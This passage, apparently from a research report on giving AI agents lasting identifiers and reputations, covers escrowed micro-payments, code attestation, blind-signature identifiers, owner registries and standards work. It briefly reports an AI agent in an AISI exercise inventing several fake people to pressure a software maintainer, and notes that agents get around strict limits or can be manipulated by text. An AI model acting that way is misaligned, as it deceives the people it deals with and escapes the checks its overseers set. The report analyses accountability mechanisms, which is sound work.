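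A small penalty for disappearing fixes this. If the buyer would lose at least $10 by disappearing, whether from a stake or a damaged record, paying is worthwhile at every step, including the last. If the trade weren't split into parts, the penalty would have to be $100. Small steps therefore allow a much less valuable name to support the same trade, though some reputation or deposit is still needed. They also reduce what copies can steal, since each copy can take only one part before its partner stops dealing with it.

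Payment systems for agents already support something similar. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, developed by Stripe and Tempo, in which a buyer can open a session backed by money in escrow and sign small vouchers as it uses a service. This works well for data or computing time, which the seller can deliver a little at a time, but badly for a password or other secret, which may be useless until the last piece arrives.

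When a trade is split into small steps, each party checks only what it has just received. A buyer can count the pages of a report as they arrive, but may not find out until much later that the figures are invented. Small steps support reciprocity between the two partners but, like escrow, don't help people outside the deal.

### Proof of which code is running

Code attestation lets customers detect when an operator replaces the model behind a name. A protected part of a processor computes a fingerprint of the program it is running and signs it with a key tied to the hardware. A customer who trusts the chip's manufacturer can compare this fingerprint with that of a tested version. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that a particular computation produced a result, without revealing the data that went into it. It doesn't require trust in the chip, but it can take a lot of computation to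 produce.

Either method can replace part of what a reputation does, because the customer needs to know how this version behaves, not who has run it. If a tested version behaves well, a new instance with the same fingerprint doesn't have to start as an unknown. But the fingerprint has to cover everything that affects behaviour, and Cahyono's experiment showed that memory alone can change how an agent behaves. Sun and colleagues point out that evidence about an agent's abilities has to include its tools and memory as well as its weights, and may become outdated when the agent gets different kinds of work.

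Some payment systems require such evidence before paying the agent. *TessPay* (2026) proposes keeping the customer's money in escrow while the agent does the task and produces cryptographic evidence that it did so. This can expose an agent that never ran the promised program, but it doesn't show whether the program did what the customer wanted. Hu and Rong write that proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment", since an agent can correctly prove that it followed a harmful policy.

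Attestation alone also doesn't deter cheating. It can show customers that an agent is running a program known to cheat, but the operator loses nothing unless customers then refuse to deal with the agent. Attestation can cover norms such as honesty or fairness only as far as somebody has tested the program in similar situations. A language-model agent reads text that other people write, so a program that behaved well in the test may still behave badly after a manipulative message.

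### Limits built into a protocol

A protocol can also make some kinds of misconduct impossible, or at least limit the damage, whatever the agent intends. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes a system for refundable purchases in which the buying agent keeps its money in a digital wallet, and a program on the blockchain enforces a spending limit. If the limit is $200, a tricked agent can't spend $2,000. AgentValve likewise caps what dishonest sellers can take.

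Other protocols check whether an agent has permission to act. The Agent Payments Protocol, introduced by Google, PayPal and others, uses signed mandates that record what a user has allowed an agent to buy, so a shop can verify that the user authorised the purchase. Hu and Rong note that a mandate doesn't show that the agent reasoned correctly, so a purchase with a valid signature may still be foolish.

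Strict limits also prevent useful work, and agents sometimes find ways around them. Hu and Rong therefore suggest stricter requirements for actions that could do more harm. An agent that only reads public information would need little more than a description of itself, while one making small, reversible payments would post a small deposit. For consequential actions, the platform would demand proofs, larger stakes and narrow permissions that expire. Reputation could help decide which agents to consider, but a good score would never exempt an agent from the checks. Hu and colleagues later made a similar recommendation, calling for rules enforced in advance.

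Limits work best for norms that designers can translate into permissions, such as not spending more than the user allowed or not opening private files. They are much weaker when the same action can be either acceptable or dishonest. In AISI's July exercise, the agent used invented identities partly by posting comments, which the site allows everyone to do. A spending limit wouldn't have stopped it, and a ban on comments would have blocked honest contributors' comments too.

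A site can limit the number of comments instead, but then it has to decide whether the limit applies to each account or each operator. If each account may post five comments a day, an operator with a hundred accounts can post 500. To hold that operator to five, the site has to know which accounts the operator runs.

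## How could AI agents be given lasting identifiers, and at what cost?

A site can limit an operator with a hundred accounts to five comments a day without knowing who the operator is, as long as it can tell that the accounts belong to the same operator. Friedman and Resnick rely on this in their preferred alternative to entry fees, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Each person can get only one such identifier for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of forums, and nobody can connect it to the person's real name.

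### One name per person

An intermediary has to check that nobody gets two identifiers for the same arena. It could simply promise to keep its list of names secret, but Friedman and Resnick use a blind signature, which lets it sign an identifier without seeing it. They explain the steps with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. Alice writes a new identifier on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
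2. The intermediary checks her signature and looks her up in its list. If she has never had an identifier for this arena, it signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet.
3. Alice gets the envelope back unopened, takes out the sheet and shows it to the other players.

On a computer, multiplying by a random number replaces the envelope. This example uses the common RSA method with very small numbers (real keys are hundreds of digits long), and every result is the remainder after division by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the power of 7, an exponent only it knows, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. Alice's identifier is 5. She picks the random number 2, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7. The intermediary signs it and returns 28. Alice divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature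 for her identifier because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28, not her identifier or the final signature.

The identifier is a public key, and Alice signs her messages with the matching private key, so nobody else can use her certificate. The intermediary could still guess who she is by watching which new identifier appears just after her request. To prevent this, she has to wait a random time before using the identifier.

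In the model, players can still take ordinary names for free, but everyone defects against players who use them. Holders of once-in-a-lifetime identifiers treat one another as they would if names were permanent. They trust newcomers and punish any veteran who broke the rule in the previous round. A cheat can return under the old identifier and be punished, or return under an ordinary name that nobody trusts. Honest newcomers no longer have to pay dues, because a new once-in-a-lifetime identifier can't belong to a returning cheat. If a tenth of the players leave each round and players err once in 100 moves, average welfare is at least 0.98. When newcomers must pay dues, it is about 0.95 even if players never err.

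Differences between rich and poor players, which made it impossible to find a good entry fee, don't matter here. If one player values each point a hundred times as much as another does, that player's gain from cheating and loss from punishment are both a hundred times as large, so the same rule deters both players.

Because of this secrecy, the intermediary can't tell a court who is behind an identifier used for fraud. It also can't cancel the identifier of someone whose key was stolen, so if it issued a replacement, that person would have two.

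### When one person runs many agents

Friedman and Resnick's players act for themselves, whereas AI agents may act for an operator. A travel company might have good reason to run 500 agents, but if every agent could get an independent identifier, an operator could have as many identifiers as it wanted. A limit of one identifier per person would therefore make no sense if it applied to each agent separately.

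The limit therefore has to apply to the principal. Each agent could have its own identifier as long as everyone can see which agents share a principal. Customers could then judge an agent by its own conduct, and the principal would still lose business if any of its agents cheated. Giving each principal a few unconnected identifiers would be a poor compromise, because a principal with three could cheat under two and still have a clean one.

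Sudden copying is also a problem when agents share their operator's record. Customers need to know how many agents are using the record, and they can't rely on the operator to tell them. A marketplace could count the operator's open deals, but it wouldn't see deals made elsewhere. If the operator is a company, someone also has to check who owns it, because one person can set up several companies.

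Personhood credentials apply a similar idea to people. Each credential shows that its holder is a human with no other credential from the same issuer, without revealing who they are. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, point out that a proof of personhood identifies a unique human, not an AI system. It could still help with agents if people were allowed to delegate it to them. All of one owner's agents would show a site the same pseudonym, so a reader on Moltbook could see whether fifty agents that agreed had fifty owners or one. However, the credential would no longer prove that a person had written a message, only that it came from a person or their agent.

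### An ID for every instance

Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system instead of to its owner. They define an instance roughly as one user's chat session. The ID consists of an identifier and information useful to those who deal with the instance. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which is used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Existing tools are less precise. For example, a token that gives software access to a hotel booking service usually identifies only the user or the device, and only to that service.

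In the basic version, the company running the AI system would issue the IDs. Each instance's ID would link to the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created.

Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents at different AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, investigators can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could probably find the same person through internet addresses, but it might take longer.

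They also worked out how an ID could survive some kinds of copying. A saved session that the user reloads would keep its ID, because its past incidents may still help explain its behaviour. If the user asks for a different answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each version would get its own ID linked to their common ancestor. If someone trains a model further, it would get a new system identifier linked to the old one. But a user can easily avoid these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

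An ID also has to resist forgery. Encrypted connections stop attackers from altering an ID in transit, and digital signatures expose IDs that attackers have invented in a trusted company's name. To stop attackers from attaching a genuine ID to their own agent, the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically to the outputs of the instance it identifies.

When used to track reputation, an instance ID is a cheap pseudonym, since opening a new chat produces another one. The incident database in the basic version covers the whole system, so it could help others predict how the system behaves, but a user who misuses one instance can start another without penalty. Deterring that user would require linking incidents to individual users. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility, but suggest that attaching a user's identity may only be appropriate when the stakes are high. They recommend limited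 trials and would let instances without an ID keep using services, perhaps with a limit on requests.

### A registry that knows the owner

Hadfield and colleagues published a design in August 2026 for tying agents to their owners. It came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators. An agent would have to register with a third party, which would link it to a legally responsible person and give it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a licence plate, the identifier would mean little to passers-by but would let the registry find the owner.

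The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, listing its models, provider, evaluations, principal and permissions, and who approved those permissions. A party dealing with the agent could ignore its identity, confirm only that its identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. If the agent tried to transfer a large sum, for instance, the other party might demand proof of authorisation or the name of the principal. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

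Unlike Friedman and Resnick's intermediary, this registry could help a victim sue. It would also hold much more information about everyone who uses agents. Hadfield and colleagues think the system could start without new laws if companies adopted existing and proposed technical standards.

They want such a system to track how agents descend from one another as operators copy, split and merge them, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't describe how. Links to ancestors, as in Chan and colleagues' proposal, work only if the operator reports each copy, and an operator can copy the files to another computer without reporting it. Storing the agent's key in protected hardware would help, because the copy wouldn't have the key it needs to sign. But the operator could still have the first computer sign for the copy.

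### Tracing a cheat and warning others

In digital identity systems, a pairwise identifier normally differs for each party its holder deals with, so that those parties can't combine what they know. Suppose an agent with such identifiers cheats twenty shops. Each shop can report the identifier it saw, and the registry can trace all twenty reports to the same principal, which makes the principal answerable to a court. But the principal doesn't acquire a reputation among shops, because the next shop sees an identifier that none of the others has seen and can't learn about the cheating by asking them.

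The profile could close this gap, but the standard fields that Hadfield and colleagues list don't include past conduct. If the registry added the number of complaints it had upheld against a principal, customers could see the record without learning the principal's name. The registry would then have to judge disputes. Another solution is one identifier per marketplace, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, so that customers could compare their experiences directly. This would protect privacy less than pairwise identifiers, since everyone in the marketplace could follow what an agent did there. A zero-knowledge proof might also let an agent show that none of its principal's identifiers had an upheld complaint, without revealing those identifiers.

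### How reliable the link has to be

Linking old and new names doesn't have to work every time. Suppose that players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma trust newcomers and that another round follows with probability *d*. A player who defects gains 1 and comes back under a new name. With probability *p*, the others recognise the cheat and defect against it from then on, which costs it the 1 it would have earned in each later round. Those rounds are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) in total, so cheating doesn't pay if *p* × *d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, that is, if

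*p* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*.

With *d* at 0.9, recognising 11% of returning cheats is enough. With *d* at 0.6, the group has to recognise 67%.

This assumes that a cheat gets only one chance to slip back in. If it can drop the new name as well and try again in the next round, each failed attempt costs it only that round. It fails in the next round with probability *p*, in the next two with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected loss is *dp* + (*dp*)² + …, or *dp*/(1 − *dp*). That is at least 1 only if

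*p* ≥ 1/(2*d*).

| Chance of another round (*d*) | Recognition needed if a cheat can return once | Recognition needed if it can keep trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

For players who expect to stay long, limiting attempts helps far more than recognising cheats accurately. A registry that knows each principal can impose such a limit, but a site that looks for returning cheats by their writing style or internet address usually can't.

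The probability *p* also depends on how many victims report the fraud. If half of them do and the registry traces 80% of the reports to the right principal, *p* is 40%, which is enough when *d* is 0.8 but not when it is 0.6. Later partners also have to check the record, which Hadfield and colleagues leave up to them. If fewer than half of them check, a known cheat still earns more on average than an honest player, who earns 1.

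Honest newcomers are punished if they are mistakenly linked to past cheats. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 newcomers are returning cheats. A method that recognises 67% of the cheats but also mistakes 1% of the honest newcomers for cheats would shut out about seven cheats and ten honest newcomers.

### What standards bodies are working on

Most current work on agent identity concerns authentication, which verifies that a message comes from the holder of an identifier, and authorisation, which determines what that holder is allowed to do. Reputation requires authentication, because otherwise anyone could act under someone else's name, but it also requires a record of conduct that others can consult.

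In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Its questions included how businesses might identify agents and which existing standards they could adapt. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the announcement of a conference talk in November. The project to demonstrate the technology was still being planned then.

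The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that NIST's project will focus on agents inside a business that controls both the agents and the systems they use. Reputation matters least there, because the business can switch off an agent that misbehaves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this setting from shared platforms with agreed rules and from open environments with no central authority. The further an agent gets from its own organisation, the less that organisation's controls can achieve. The report lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that NIST's work isn't binding, though it often influences regulators and government purchasing.

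*Back to the Future*, an August blog post by two NIST specialists, warns that many people give agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell whether the person or the agent did something. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, bound to the user or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived access keys, since anyone who finds one can use it. A follow-up post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October.

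An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), goes further and proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent. That limits what a thief can do with a stolen identity, but the agent's reputation would expire with it. An agent could limit the damage from theft and still keep its reputation if its key changed but its identifier stayed the same. eBay used to do something similar by carrying over users' feedback when they changed their names through the site. A standard for agents would have to state which part is permanent.

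The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to websites, told NIST that an agent's identity becomes unclear when it starts sub-agents or runs with different instructions. Current systems have no standard way to record that two agents share a model but work in different contexts, so an attacker could reuse a trusted agent's identity in a context where nobody should trust that agent. Agents also often lack an identifier that works everywhere.

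Hood's *AGTP Identifier Chain* (2026) comes much closer to supporting reputation. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which hasn't adopted it. The June version was due to expire on 3 December. Each agent would have a permanent identifier computed from its founding document, and a second would lead to its owner's legal identity. An owner could still create a new agent with a blank history, but the owner's identifier would stay the same. Agents without a traceable owner would get the lowest level of trust.

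Hood's design also makes a record hard to edit. Every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the agent's previous entry, so deleting an entry from the middle leaves a visible gap. This would prevent the selective deletion that destroys cooperation in Pei's model. Deleting the newest entries leaves no gap, though, so somebody else, such as the customer in the last deal, would have to keep a copy.

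Hood's rules require a new identifier when an agent changes owners, so that nobody can buy a good name and cheat under it. But because the name can't be sold, an owner who is about to leave the market has less reason to protect it. A buyer could also get around the rule by acquiring the company that owns the agent, since the agent's legal owner wouldn't change.

Companies already sell parts of such systems. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. According to *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026), groups working on ways to verify agents and obtain human approval include the company iProov, the login-standards body FIDO and GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in *US Intelligence Chief Calls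 for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) that the US government doesn't have a unified system for its own agents. The open register ERC-8004 is unusual in including ratings, but almost anyone can fake them.

### Who can follow an agent around

A personal agent that runs for years under one identifier reveals a lot about its owner. Chan and colleagues compare such an identifier to the cookies that track people across websites. Companies could record which identifiers they encounter and combine their records, even if the identifiers contain no personal information. Advertisers, political campaigns or governments could then try to influence particular people through their agents. The times and details of an agent's actions might also reveal the owner's identity, and a blind signature can't prevent that.

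Friedman and Resnick's solution is to choose carefully the size of the arena, meaning the range of activities covered by one identifier. In a larger arena, misconduct has wider consequences for the offender, but privacy is harder to keep. They cite a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder in an online support group. After the group expelled her, she deceived other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. Those groups could have recognised her if she had had a single identifier for all support groups. But members of Alcoholics Anonymous may not want anyone to connect what they say there with what they say elsewhere, and someone who sells sex toys may want a different name for selling children's toys.

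A registry that can trace every agent to a person is also dangerous because a hacker could steal its database or a government could demand access to it. Splitting the data between the registry and a neutral third party would protect against a single theft, but not against a government that can give orders to both. Requiring traceable identifiers only for agents that act for businesses or handle large sums could limit the damage, since most personal agents would be exempt. Hadfield and colleagues likewise want stricter requirements for riskier actions, such as opening bank accounts or renting AI chips.

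### Who gets left out

Every scheme that limits people to one identifier each has to verify who they are, which excludes anyone whose documents the issuer doesn't accept. People who run an agent on their own computer could also lose access to services if only large AI companies can issue IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for issuing IDs, similar to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections.

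Chan and colleagues also worry that services would start to rank users. If some information in an ID correlates with fraud, services may turn away everyone it applies to, including people who have done nothing wrong.

A lifelong identifier also means that nobody can escape an undeserved record by changing names, the way American banks with German names could in 1917. But records don't have to last forever. In the model above, with *d* at 0.9 and *p* at 40%, excluding a recognised cheat for four rounds is enough to make cheating unprofitable, provided it can't return sooner under another name. Letting old entries expire therefore weakens deterrence only slightly among players who stay for a long time, but it makes the record less useful for predicting behaviour.

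### The power of the registry

Friedman and Resnick recognise that whoever issues once-in-a-lifetime identifiers has a monopoly, because competing issuers would have to share their lists to stop a person from getting an identifier from each of them. They suggest auctioning the right to be the issuer, fixing the price and waiting time by contract, and auditing the issuer to make sure it doesn't give anybody two identifiers. Issuing an identifier costs very little, so they expect this arrangement to work reasonably well.

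An auction can keep the price down, but it doesn't settle who decides on exclusions. If every serious marketplace requires registration, a registry that deletes an agent by mistake or under political pressure puts that agent out of business everywhere. Having the registry rule on complaints as well would make up for the weakness of pairwise identifiers, but it would give the registry even more power. The registry would then need an appeals process and rules about evidence, and both would slow down the warnings meant to protect the next customer.

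### Stolen and rented names

Even a perfect registry can't stop people from renting out their identifiers. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to do so, and Chan and colleagues note that the borrower could do lasting damage to the lender's reputation. But someone who never plans to sell on a marketplace loses nothing if their identifier gets a bad reputation there. That person might rent it out for $20, and an operator that could use it to cheat customers out of $1,000 through a hundred copies of an agent would pay that.

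The rent then works like an entry fee and deters only those who have little to gain. The rent is higher in a larger arena because the lender has more to lose. If people who lent their names for use on one marketplace could also lose access to banks and online shops, far fewer would do it for $20. People desperate for money might do it anyway, and they would bear the punishment.

Someone whose ID is stolen is worse off than someone who sells theirs for $20, because the victim gets nothing for it. Chan and colleagues warn that trusting IDs too much could lead to false accusations against people who lack the resources to defend themselves. They argue that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

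### Agents that never register

Some agents will have no identifier, for instance because a criminal is hiding who runs them. Hadfield and colleagues also consider agents without a human principal, which might run on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. In Friedman and Resnick's model, such agents aren't a problem, because every honest player has a once-in-a-lifetime identifier and nobody trusts a player who lacks one. But while registration is still rare, lacking an identifier is a much weaker warning sign, because most unregistered agents will be harmless. During that period, it is better to let them in with limits on how much they can do, as Chan and colleagues suggest, than to ban them.

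A marketplace can turn away unregistered agents only if it can tell that they are agents. The NIST post says that businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when the agent logs in with a person's password. In AISI's July exercise, an agent used several invented people to pressure a software maintainer. A registration rule would have been of little use to a maintainer who thought those people were human.

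Chan and colleagues suggested requiring IDs from anyone who fails a test designed to tell humans from machines, but saw such tests as a temporary solution because software was getting better at passing them. Without a reliable test, a site that wants to keep out unregistered agents has to ask everyone else to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that this would burden people who have nothing to do with agents. A person who has passed the check can also still hand the account to an agent. This matters little to a site that only wants to limit how much each person posts, but it defeats the purpose of the check on a site whose members want to know that they are talking to a human.
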